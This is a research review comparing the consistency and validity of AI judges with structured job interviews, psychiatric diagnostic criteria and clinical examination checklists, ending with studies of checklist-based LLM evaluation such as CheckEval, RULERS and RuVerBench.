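Most of the disagreement is about an adjustment for range restriction. Researchers can measure job performance only for people who were hired. If the interview helped decide who was hired, those people's interview scores will be bunched near the top, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers adjust the correlation upward to estimate what it would be among all applicants.

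Oh and colleagues reanalysed McDaniel and colleagues' data. They first adjusted for structured-interview studies with weak results that may never have been published, which lowered the average observed correlation from 0.27 to 0.20. The figure for unstructured interviews was 0.19 and needed no adjustment. Corrections for random error in the job ratings and for range restriction then raised the structured figure to 0.45 and the unstructured figure to 0.56. The unstructured figure rose more because their method of correcting for range restriction gives less reliable interviews a larger correction.

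Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that corrections like this are usually much too large. In about 80% of the studies in this field, researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had almost never used the interview under study to hire them, so their scores should not be tightly bunched. Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the correction where they had no sound basis for it. They also added a newer meta-analysis in which the observed correlations were 0.36 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews were the best single predictor of job performance among the methods they compared.

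Critics replied that range restriction can be large among current employees too. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that ability tests show similar validity in studies of applicants and of employees, which would imply similar restriction in both. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett and colleagues answer that employers in a large data set their critics cite had not used the test to hire anyone. They also point to a 1984 review in which the average validity of ability tests was 0.34 among current employees and 0.26 where employers had used the test for hiring, which fits their argument.

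Sackett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, though most of the evidence in the exchange concerns ability tests, not interviews. The observed correlations also favour structured interviews in both sets of studies, but the advantage in the older set is slight after adjusting for unpublished results. Structure probably improves prediction, but it is uncertain by how much.

The validity of structured interviews also varies widely around the average. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues estimate that it lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Some of the variation may come from the interviewers. In *The Variability of Criterion-Related Validity Estimates Among Interviewers and Interview Panels* (2006), 64 senior US Army sergeants and other non-commissioned officers gave the same structured interview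 to 944 junior ones, and some interviewers' ratings predicted performance considerably better than others'.

Better questions may explain part of the improvement. Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001), in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews*, found that structured interviews focus more on qualities closely related to job performance. An employer who fixes the questions has to decide what the job requires, and asking about the right things can improve prediction even if agreement stays the same. In Huffcutt's 1992 study, however, validity first rose with standardization and then fell. Scoring candidates on several set criteria also worked better than giving one overall score or scoring every answer separately.

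### What carries over to AI judges

An operator can give an AI judge exactly the same transcript twice, but no employer can repeat a live interview exactly. Rerunning the judge therefore leaves out even more sources of disagreement than having a panel rate one interview.

| Source of disagreement | Separate interviews | One panel | One AI judge rerun on a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate answers differently | Counted | Left out | Left out |
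| Interviewers ask different questions | Counted | Left out | Left out |
| Judges have different standards | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| A judge's own scoring varies | Counted | Counted | Counted |

For this reason, a test-retest reliability of 0.94 for an AI judge cannot be compared with 0.44 for separate interviewers. Two different AI judges reading one transcript are closer to a panel, as are two clinicians rating the same recorded patient.

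Whether the missing errors matter depends on what the operator wants to know. A reviewer of the order page is judging the exact code the shop will merge, so it doesn't matter that the programmer might have written it better on another day. But a developer who uses an AI judge to compare two models wants to know how good their answers usually are. Rejudging one answer from each model 50 times gives a precise score for those two answers only. To learn about the models, the developer needs new answers, preferably to many different questions.

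The benefit of standard interview questions carries over only partly to AI judges. A judge that reads a fixed transcript already sees the same evidence in every run, like a member of an interview panel. A reviewer that chooses which of the shop's files to open may see different evidence in each run, much as managers do when they interview a candidate separately, so telling it which files to read should make more difference.

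The case for combining ratings by formula seems to apply more directly to AI judges. A judge that answers a checklist and then picks its own overall verdict can weigh identical answers differently from one run to the next, as the two managers did.

Averaging helps less when every vote comes from the same model, because repeated runs share the same biases. Four interviewers have different habits and preferences, which partly cancel out. The attenuation formula also doesn't account for these shared biases if the operator enters a judge's test-retest reliability. For Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable despite its position bias, the formula would give a cap on validity above 0.99.

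## What diagnostic criteria and checklists did for agreement between clinicians

Two psychiatrists can examine the same patient and diagnose different illnesses, and they usually have no blood test to show who is right. To reduce such disagreement, American psychiatrists in 1980 adopted a list of symptoms for each disorder and a rule for how many a patient must have, which resemble an AI judge's checklist and pass rule. Medical schools made a similar change when examiners began to grade trainees by ticking off actions on a list.

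### Why psychiatrists disagreed

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. They agreed on the specific diagnosis 54% of the time, and 81% of the time when both said they were certain. AI judges are similarly most consistent on clear cases.

Part of the disagreement came from asking psychiatrists for a single diagnosis. When each psychiatrist gave a preferred and an alternative diagnosis, at least one of the first psychiatrist's diagnoses matched one of the second's in 82% of cases. The psychiatrists also rated how depressed each patient was on a four-point scale, and 99% of the paired ratings differed by at most one point. Both tests are lenient. Two people picking at random from a four-point scale would land within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

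A second study from the same group, by Ward and colleagues, looked for the causes of disagreement. Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues (2006), in *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, describe how one psychiatrist interviewed the patient, a second did so after a few minutes' rest, and the two then met to work out why they had disagreed. The psychiatrists attributed 5% of the disagreements to the patient, 32.5% to the clinician and 62.5% to the classification, whose categories were too loosely defined.

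These shares are less reliable than they look. The psychiatrists were explaining their own disagreements and may have found it easier to blame the manual than a colleague. The patient's share would probably have been larger if the interviews had been days apart instead of minutes. But Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) also concluded that the largest source of unreliability was that psychiatrists used different rules for including patients in a diagnosis or excluding them from it.

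Spitzer later divided the causes into finer categories, which *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran* summarizes. The table merges two of his categories, both about changes in the patient, and adds the most obvious remedy for each cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The patient changes | A low mood lifts between interviews | Hold the interviews close together |
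| The clinicians learn different things | The patient admits suicidal thoughts to only one of them | Fix the questions |
| They interpret the same answer differently | Only one thinks the patient's poor concentration is bad enough to count | Define each symptom |
| They apply different criteria | Only one requires the low mood to have lasted two weeks | Write down the criteria |

The last two causes matter most for an AI judge that reads a fixed text, because it may be unclear what counts as a flaw and how many flaws justify a rejection.

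### Written criteria and structured interviews

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's list of diagnoses. According to Aboraya and colleagues, its first two editions described disorders so briefly that they had little effect on practice. Meanwhile, researchers in St. Louis wrote explicit criteria for 15 conditions, and Spitzer and others expanded these to cover 25. In 1980, the third edition, DSM-III, used explicit criteria throughout the manual.

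For example, to meet the criteria for a major depressive episode, a patient must have had a low mood or a loss of pleasure for two weeks, along with four other symptoms from a list that includes insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration. A psychiatrist who thinks of depression mainly as guilt and one who thinks of it mainly as exhaustion now have to apply the same rule.

Even with written criteria, two clinicians may ask about different symptoms. In an ordinary interview, clinicians tend to pursue whatever is troubling the patient most that day. Aboraya and colleagues give the example of a patient who talks about sadness at one visit and flashbacks at the next, and who may be diagnosed with depression the first time and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) the second.

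The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) addresses this by building the criteria into its questions. Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt (1994), in *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R*, explain that the SCID takes the interviewer through the disorders in a set order, modelled on the decision trees of experienced diagnosticians. The interviewer can still rephrase a question, challenge an answer or ask for more detail before deciding whether a symptom is present.

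A rival, the Diagnostic Interview Schedule, leaves much less to judgment. Interviewers without clinical training read standard questions, the patient answers yes or no, and a computer produces the diagnosis. Critics doubted that these diagnoses were valid, and Spitzer concluded that diagnosis probably still required clinicians.

Neither kind of interview helps much if clinicians disagree about what a symptom is. Another interview, the World Health Organization's SCAN, therefore has a separate glossary that defines the symptom behind each question and gives reasons for ruling out similar ones. A checklist for an AI judge may need a glossary too. Each judge has to choose its own threshold to answer "Is the page slow?" unless the checklist defines "slow" as, for example, taking two seconds or more to load.

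Clinicians can also ignore the criteria. In *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, over half of the clinicians surveyed reported diagnosing schizophrenia in patients who did not meet the DSM criteria. About half also reported disagreements over patients who did meet them.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Early results with written criteria were encouraging. The DSM-III field trials had an overall kappa of 0.72 for most mental disorders and 0.64 for personality disorders, according to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran a more demanding test.

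*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 11 academic centres. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient separately, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computerized checklist of the criteria. The interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. The researchers included extra patients with rarer disorders to get more precise estimates, and weighted the results to match each clinic's usual mix of patients. They also kept patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

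| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa, all sites combined | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Whether these results are good depends partly on the labels. Regier and colleagues call any kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", while Segal and colleagues call anything below 0.50 "poor", so agreement on schizophrenia was good by one standard and poor by the other. Some psychiatrists had objected before the results appeared. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a 2012 letter to a psychiatric journal, described accepting kappas that other fields of medicine treat as unreliable as a step backward. The letter cites a study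 of children's skin lesions whose authors described a reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor.

The low figure for depression is the most surprising, because depression is common and its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. Kappa depends on how common a diagnosis is, but that cannot explain the gap between depression and PTSD. At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in about 42% of patients and depression in about 36%, yet kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. If *p* is the share of patients who receive a diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician confirms it is

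$$p + \kappa(1 - p)$$

This gives 82% for PTSD and 52% for depression, so when one Houston clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, there was only about an even chance that another would make the same diagnosis.

Regier and colleagues attribute much of the problem to patients with several overlapping disorders. One clinician might diagnose a veteran with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another might decide that PTSD explains every symptom and record only that. They would agree only on PTSD. DSM-III had prevented such disagreements with a strict hierarchy, in which a diagnosis of a more serious disorder ruled out less serious ones. Later editions removed much of the hierarchy because it discarded useful information about patients.

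Overlap with PTSD probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement, since the kappa for depression was also 0.28 in the children's clinics. But overlapping items would make agreement harder on any checklist. If an order page crashes because the programmer didn't check for an empty list, one AI reviewer may report the crash and the missing check as two problems, while another reports only one. The reviewers' instructions need to specify whether one fault can count twice.

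Clinicians using the same criteria also agreed much more at some clinics than at others. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. A single reliability figure for a set of criteria can therefore mislead, because it also reflects the patients and clinicians in the study.

### Recorded and repeated interviews

The earlier, higher figures came partly from easier tests. In a third of the DSM-III cases, both clinicians rated the same interview. In the reliability studies for DSM-IV, the patients came from carefully selected groups, and clinicians often watched the same videotape, so they heard exactly the same thing.

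Two SCID studies reviewed by Segal and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Skre and colleagues had raters score audiotapes of 54 interviews. Williams and colleagues had pairs of professionals separately interview each of 390 patients within two weeks.

| Diagnosis | Same interview, on tape | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.95 | 0.56 |
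| Panic disorder | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Kappa was lower with separate interviews than with taped ones for every diagnosis except bipolar disorder, and the taped sample contained only two cases of that. The comparison is imperfect because the taped interviews came from a Norwegian study of twins and the separate interviews from clinics in the United States and Germany. Chmielewski and colleagues compared the two methods directly in 2015 and likewise found that agreement depended on whether the second clinician rated a recording or interviewed the patient again.

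Agreement is sometimes only slightly lower when clinicians interview a patient separately than when they do so jointly. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarizes research that found this for the newest version of the SCID, with a kappa for major depression of at least 0.75 in both cases. In the DSM-5 field trials, where clinicians chose their own questions, the kappa for major depression was 0.28. Fixed questions may explain part of the difference, though the patients and the clinicians' training also differed.

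A recording can also reveal the first clinician's opinion. SCID interviewers may skip the rest of a section once the patient denies the main symptoms, so a listener who hears the interviewer move on can guess the conclusion. Riskind and colleagues avoided this in a study of 75 videotaped outpatients by having interviewers ask every question about the two disorders under study. Kappa was 0.72 for depression and 0.79 for generalized anxiety, lower than in the Norwegian tapes. Similarly, when one AI judge checks another's work, its verdict is not independent if it sees the first judge's notes or only the files the first judge opened.

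A diagnosis can change from one interview to the next even when the questions are standardized. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports on a standardized interview that 60 people took twice, about nine days apart. Kappa for agreement between the two interviews was 0.90 for PTSD but 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

Clinicians can also disagree when they all see the same evidence. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes an international survey in which clinicians diagnosed patients from the same written case descriptions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two clinicians agreed about half the time. The raters of the SCID tapes did much better, probably because the interview they heard followed the criteria point by point. This suggests that an AI judge needs to be told which features of the text to look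 for, as well as being given the same text every time.

### The objection that criteria bought agreement without validity

Clinicians can agree on a diagnosis that does not correspond to any real illness. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably but which does not identify a single disease. Critics of the DSM argue that many of its categories have a similar weakness. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* finds little evidence of natural boundaries between most mental disorders, or between them and normal health. If symptoms vary continuously, a rule that requires four of them sets a cutoff that does not match any natural boundary.

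Another danger is that clinicians come to treat the list as if it were the illness. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) argues that the criteria for schizophrenia are indicators of the condition, not the condition itself. Its inner nature is unclear, and researchers could always add more indicators.

Two patients can also satisfy the same diagnostic rule without sharing a symptom. DSM-5 lists 11 symptoms of alcohol use disorder and requires at least two, so 2,036 combinations qualify. An AI judge's pass rule can hide differences in the same way if it counts a leaked password and a slow page as one failed answer each.

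Structured interviews can also change which diagnosis a patient receives. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*, a meta-analysis on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, found only fair agreement between diagnoses from structured and ordinary interviews.

Defenders reply that unreliable diagnoses could not have been valid either. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, each study of "patients with the disorder" includes a different mixture of people, and researchers should not expect them to respond alike to treatment. Regier and colleagues therefore see reliability as preparation for tests of validity, such as whether patients with the same diagnosis have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment or have relatives with the same disorder.

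The history of the DSM gives this reply some support. Once DSM-III had fixed the criteria, large surveys found that many people met the criteria for several disorders at once. This was evidence against the strict hierarchy, so the editors removed parts of it in the next revision. Explicit criteria made such problems easier to find than they would have been with the vague descriptions of earlier editions. But the reply works only if someone carries out those tests and changes the criteria in response, since agreement alone would have given the editors no reason to change anything.

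Psychiatrists can also gather more evidence before they make a diagnosis. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* notes that two earlier researchers, Robins and Guze, used an "undiagnosed" category for patients whose first symptoms were ambiguous, so that clinicians would examine them again later. The field trials did not test whether diagnoses become more reliable when the same clinician follows a patient over time.

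### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools often test trainees on simulated tasks, such as stitching a wound or resuscitating a mannequin. An examiner may tick off each required action on a checklist or give global ratings of qualities such as skill with instruments. Many educators expected checklists to be more objective.

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined 45 studies that used both methods on a total of 1,819 trainees.

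| Type of reliability | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between tasks | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Examiners agreed with one another about equally well under both methods, and the small advantage for checklists is well within the margin of error. Both figures may overstate agreement in ordinary use, because many studies deliberately mixed beginners with experts, whom examiners can easily tell apart.

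Global ratings were more consistent from task to task than checklist scores. One likely reason is that examiners nearly always used the same global scale for every task, while each task had its own checklist. The difference in consistency between items is harder to interpret, because many checklists covered several skills, and a trainee can be good at one and bad at another. High consistency between global ratings could also mean that an examiner who liked one thing about a trainee rated everything else higher.

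Most of the global ratings were structured too, so these results do not show that structure is useless. The average global scale had six items, and many scales described the behaviour required for each score. The average checklist had 19 yes-or-no items. The review therefore compares a short form made up of graded judgments with a long form made up of binary ones. Neither resembles the unstructured job interview, or an AI judge that simply chooses a score.

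Checklists and global ratings usually ranked trainees similarly, with an average correlation of 0.76. But in 39 of the 45 studies, the same examiner filled in both forms, so one set of marks may have influenced the other. Both methods usually distinguished junior from senior trainees about equally well, but when they differed, global ratings typically did better.

Checklist scores may not reflect expertise because they reward thoroughness. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions to ask a patient with chest pain. A student who has memorized all 20 gets full marks, while an experienced doctor who recognizes the problem after six well-chosen questions gets only six marks. Every examiner would agree on both scores. Yes-or-no items also don't record how well the trainee did something, and a checklist has no penalty for a dangerous mistake that its writer did not foresee.

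Regehr and colleagues found that experts' global ratings were more consistent across tasks than checklist scores and had better evidence of validity. Examiners' global ratings did not improve when they also completed a checklist. Ma, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) studied the insertion of a tube into a large vein and also questioned whether checklists should be the preferred way to assess such procedures.

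The advantage of global ratings may depend on who gives them. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists are particularly useful to examiners less familiar with the task, and may reduce the need for training. An expert can notice what a list leaves out, but an inexperienced examiner may not know what to look for without one. It is unclear whether an AI judge is more like the expert or the inexperienced examiner, and this probably depends on the task. Almost all of the studies concerned technical skills, so the results may not carry over to reasoning or communication.

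Checklists also move some of the judgment from the examiner to the person who writes the list. In 26 of the 45 studies, the writers justified the checklist's content by expert agreement. Ilgen and colleagues point out that because each task needs its own list, each list needs its own evidence that it measures the right thing.

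## Splitting an AI judge's verdict into checklist questions

Clinical examiners agreed with one another about as well using a short rating scale as using a checklist. AI judges seem to gain more from checklists, at least in how often different judges agree. There is weaker evidence that a checklist makes an AI judge more accurate or more likely to repeat its own verdicts.

### How a checklist judge works

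Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, describe a method that later researchers often use as a standard of comparison. It replaces a single score, such as 3 out of 5 for fluency, with the share of yes answers to a list of questions. For the fluency of a summary, the steps are:

1. **Choose criteria.** People divide fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues tried leaving this step to a language model, but it often confused one quality with another, such as coherence with fluency.
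2. **Write questions.** People write a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A yes always counts in the summary's favour.
3. **Add more questions.** GPT-4o writes variations and more detailed versions, such as whether names are spelled correctly.
4. **Filter them.** GPT-4o removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different quality, or could have a yes answer for a bad summary.
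5. **Answer them.** The judge reads the summary and answers yes or no to each question, with several questions in one request.
6. **Combine the answers.** A program divides the number of yes answers by the number of questions, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

For fluency, people wrote 4 questions, GPT-4o added 35 and the filter removed 4, which left 35. Each question has the same weight. Lee and colleagues also tried learning weights from human scores, but the learned weights did not improve most judges.

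### Agreement among 12 judges

To test the method, Lee and colleagues had 12 models, ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o, judge 1,600 summaries and a set of chatbot replies. Each model also judged the same texts with G-Eval, an earlier method in which the judge gives one score for each quality. The table shows agreement between judges, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

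| Judges | Summaries, single score | Summaries, checklist | Replies, single score | Replies, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three large open-weight models | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Three small models | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Checklists raised agreement in every group, though hardly at all for small models judging replies. The paper's main result is an average gain of 0.45, which matches its results in Krippendorff's alpha. Averaging the kappas the same way gives a gain of only about 0.23. The two measures are usually close, but for the large models' single scores on replies, alpha is 0.01 and kappa is 0.51. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, and the smaller figure seems safer.

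Judges may also agree more on checklist answers because they have two options instead of five. Lee and colleagues checked this by converting the single scores to "high" or "low". On summaries, kappa for all 12 judges rose from 0.19 to 0.28, still well below the checklist's 0.48. On replies, it rose to about 0.39, much closer to the checklist's 0.45. For the three judges that best matched human ratings of the replies, the converted scores agreed slightly more than the checklist answers did (0.58 against 0.57).

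Differences between the questions can inflate kappa too. Suppose every judge answers yes to one question and no to another for every summary. When the answers to both questions are pooled, half are yes and the judges always agree, so kappa is 1, even though the answers don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Lee and colleagues seem to have pooled the answers to all their questions, so some of the agreement may have come from this.

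The checklist also made the choice of judge matter less. On summaries, the average correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48, and the variance of this correlation across the 12 judges fell from 0.0100 to 0.0019 (a drop in standard deviation from 0.10 to about 0.04). Weaker judges gained most. Mistral-Small rose from 0.18 to 0.45, while Mistral-Large, already the best judge, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. These figures measure variation between models. Every judge ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the experiment does not show whether a checklist makes repeated runs of the same model agree more often.

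People who used the same checklist agreed with each other less than the AI judges did. Three people answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries, with a kappa of 0.53. The three large models had a kappa of 0.88 on the relevance questions across the full set. When Lee and colleagues treated the three people and three large models as one group, kappa was 0.49. The samples differ in size, but the models seem to interpret the questions in similar ways that people do not share.

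### Less room for interpretation

A checklist could make verdicts more consistent in two ways. The simpler one is that it leaves the judge less to decide. A judge that rates the order page from 1 to 5 must choose which problems matter, how much each one matters, and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Lee and colleagues suspect that broad criteria and unclear boundaries between scores are the main reasons judges disagree, much as the psychiatrists blamed most of their disagreements on loosely defined categories. A judge that answers a checklist question such as "Does it keep passwords out of log files?" avoids most of the choices that a rating requires.

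### When errors cancel

A checklist can also help because mistakes on different questions partly cancel. If a judge wrongly answers yes to one question and wrongly answers no to another, the share of yes answers is still correct.

How much cancels depends on whether the mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose a judge answers *k* questions, the error in each answer has variance *s*², and the errors on any two questions have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *k* terms of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of different questions. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

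$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is *s*²/*k*, so the operator can make it as small as they like by adding questions. Otherwise, the variance never falls below *rs*², however many questions they add. The table gives the variance as a share of the variance for one question.

| Number of questions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
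| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 25 | 4% | 23% | 52% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an endless checklist is no better than two questions with independent errors.

Errors on a real checklist are probably correlated, because one misreading can affect several answers. An AI reviewer that overlooks the file where the shop cleans the text customers type will get every question about that text wrong. Overlapping questions also make errors correlated. In one example from Lee and colleagues, three of the eight questions about a chatbot reply ask in different words whether its meaning is clear.

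None of their experiments measures *r*, but two results suggest that it is high. For summaries, people wrote 15 questions, and GPT-4o's filtered additions brought the total to 113. The larger checklist raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.46 to 0.48. Seven times as many questions should have helped much more if the errors had been independent, although the added questions may also have been worse. In a separate test on chatbot replies, averaging three single scores from Mistral-Large left its correlation with human ratings unchanged at 0.64, so most of that judge's error seems to persist from run to run.

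The formula also describes only how widely errors spread around their average. Suppose the correct answers to 20 questions are 12 yes and 8 no, and a lenient judge wrongly answers yes to a quarter of the questions that should get a no. It will score the work 0.70 instead of 0.60, and adding more questions of the same kind will not correct this. Averaging also does not help when passing requires every answer to be yes, because one wrong no fails sound work.

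### Locked checklists and quoted evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, add further controls in a system called RULERS, which has three stages.

In the first, a language model converts a human-written rubric into 20 checklist items, with rules about what counts as evidence for each. Software saves the checklist to a file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The judge uses this same file for every piece of work, scoring each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present.

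Locking the checklist makes the judge grade every essay by the same items, but converting the same rubric again could produce a different checklist. Hong and colleagues converted each rubric three times and always got 20 items. For a rubric on summaries, however, the number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2. A locked checklist is one sample from many possible checklists, so Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's objection to a fixed random seed applies to it too.

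In the second stage, the judge receives the essay as numbered sentences, scores each item and quotes sentences as evidence. A program checks that the quoted words appear in the cited sentence. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the answer. Some answers cannot be supported by a single quotation. A reviewer of the order page can quote the line that writes the password to the log, but no single line shows that passwords appear nowhere in the logs. For judgments about a whole document, RULERS accepts a short statement with sample quotations, and it lowers the confidence of answers with little direct evidence.

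The program then combines the item scores into a score for each trait, such as organization. If five items score 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the essay earns 6 of 10 possible points, or 60%. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score 60% of the way up is 4.

The third stage calibrates the scores with 200 examples that people have already graded. A regression fitted to these examples predicts the human score from the trait scores and signals of the judge's uncertainty. The program then adjusts the predictions to match the distribution of human scores. For instance, if people gave the top grade to 5% of the 200 examples, the highest 5% of predictions also get it.

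Hong and colleagues measured agreement with people using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. They tested four models as judges on four kinds of writing, and RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations. On a set of 7,421 argumentative essays, RULERS scored between 0.68 and 0.72 depending on the model, while judges that gave a single score got 0.20 to 0.48. With GPT-4o-mini, RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with about 1,400 for a single score.

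They also tested three versions of each rubric: the original, one in reverse order and one reworded. RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady across the three, while agreement tended to vary more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics. Individual essays may still have changed score, because two versions of a rubric can produce equal overall agreement with people while leading to errors on different essays. All the judges ran at temperature zero, and the experiment did not measure how often RULERS repeats a score under identical instructions.

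### How much of the gain is calibration

The other methods in the main comparison were not calibrated, which gave RULERS an advantage. A judge that ranks essays correctly but scores them all too low will agree poorly with people until someone adjusts its scale. Hong and colleagues therefore calibrated the other methods with the same 200 examples, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Material | Single score | Single score, calibrated | CheckEval | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
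|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Text written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Calibrating the single score closed about a third of the gap to RULERS on the two essay sets and a little over half on the other two sets. On summaries, the remaining gap is within the margin of error, and with only 100 graded examples the calibrated single score was ahead of RULERS, at 0.37 against 0.34.

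Calibration may also explain part of the remaining gap. For the other methods, the regression received only each essay's final score, but for RULERS it received several trait scores and uncertainty signals. With these it could learn, for example, that human graders care more about evidence than about grammar. A fairer test would also give the regression separate trait scores from a judge without a locked checklist or quotations.

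Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. Agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 without the lock, by 0.02 to 0.05 without the quotations, and by 0.04 to 0.11 without the step that matches the spread of human scores. They never removed the regression, so these tests do not show how much it contributes. Some of the drops are smaller than their margins of error.

The comparison gives little support for ordinary checklists. Before calibration, CheckEval clearly beat the single score on only one of the four materials and did worse on two. After calibration, the two methods differed by at most about 0.02 on each material.

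### When checklists fail to help

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, including shorter, longer and more specific versions. Eight judge models, most of them small, then used the checklists to choose the better answer in 885 pairs and to score 250 answers from 1 to 5.

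Checklists usually helped in the paired comparisons, where six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. In the scoring task, every judge got both its best and its worst results with a checklist. No single way of writing the checklist worked best throughout.

The researchers also tried using a checklist only where it seemed necessary. Each judge first evaluated the material ten times without a checklist, and received one only if its verdicts varied enough. In the paired comparisons, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, and for several judges it was often better than always or never using a checklist. In the scoring task, it made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

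The results may be weak because these judges filled in the checklist and then chose the overall verdict themselves. Job interviewers likewise showed no clear benefit from separate ratings unless a formula combined them.

The human scores were also a poor standard. On the easier half of the scoring tasks, the correlation between human raters was only 0.35, which limits how well any judge could match them. Furuhashi and colleagues examined a sample of checklist items that had lowered a judge's agreement with people and considered more than 85% of them reasonable. The judge may have applied these reasonable items badly, or the human raters may have ignored them.

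### Mistakes on single questions

A checklist score can only be as good as the answers to its questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such questions in a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each question asks whether a research report, or the full record of an AI agent's coding work, meets one requirement. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every case, agreed on 90.4% of them and then resolved their disagreements on the rest.

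Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of the research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. GPT-5.4 was the best judge of the coding records, with 89.4%. The human labellers, measured against the final labels, averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. Both judges were leading models in spring 2026, and their successors probably make fewer mistakes. The weakest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 51.6% on the reports, where guessing would give 50%.

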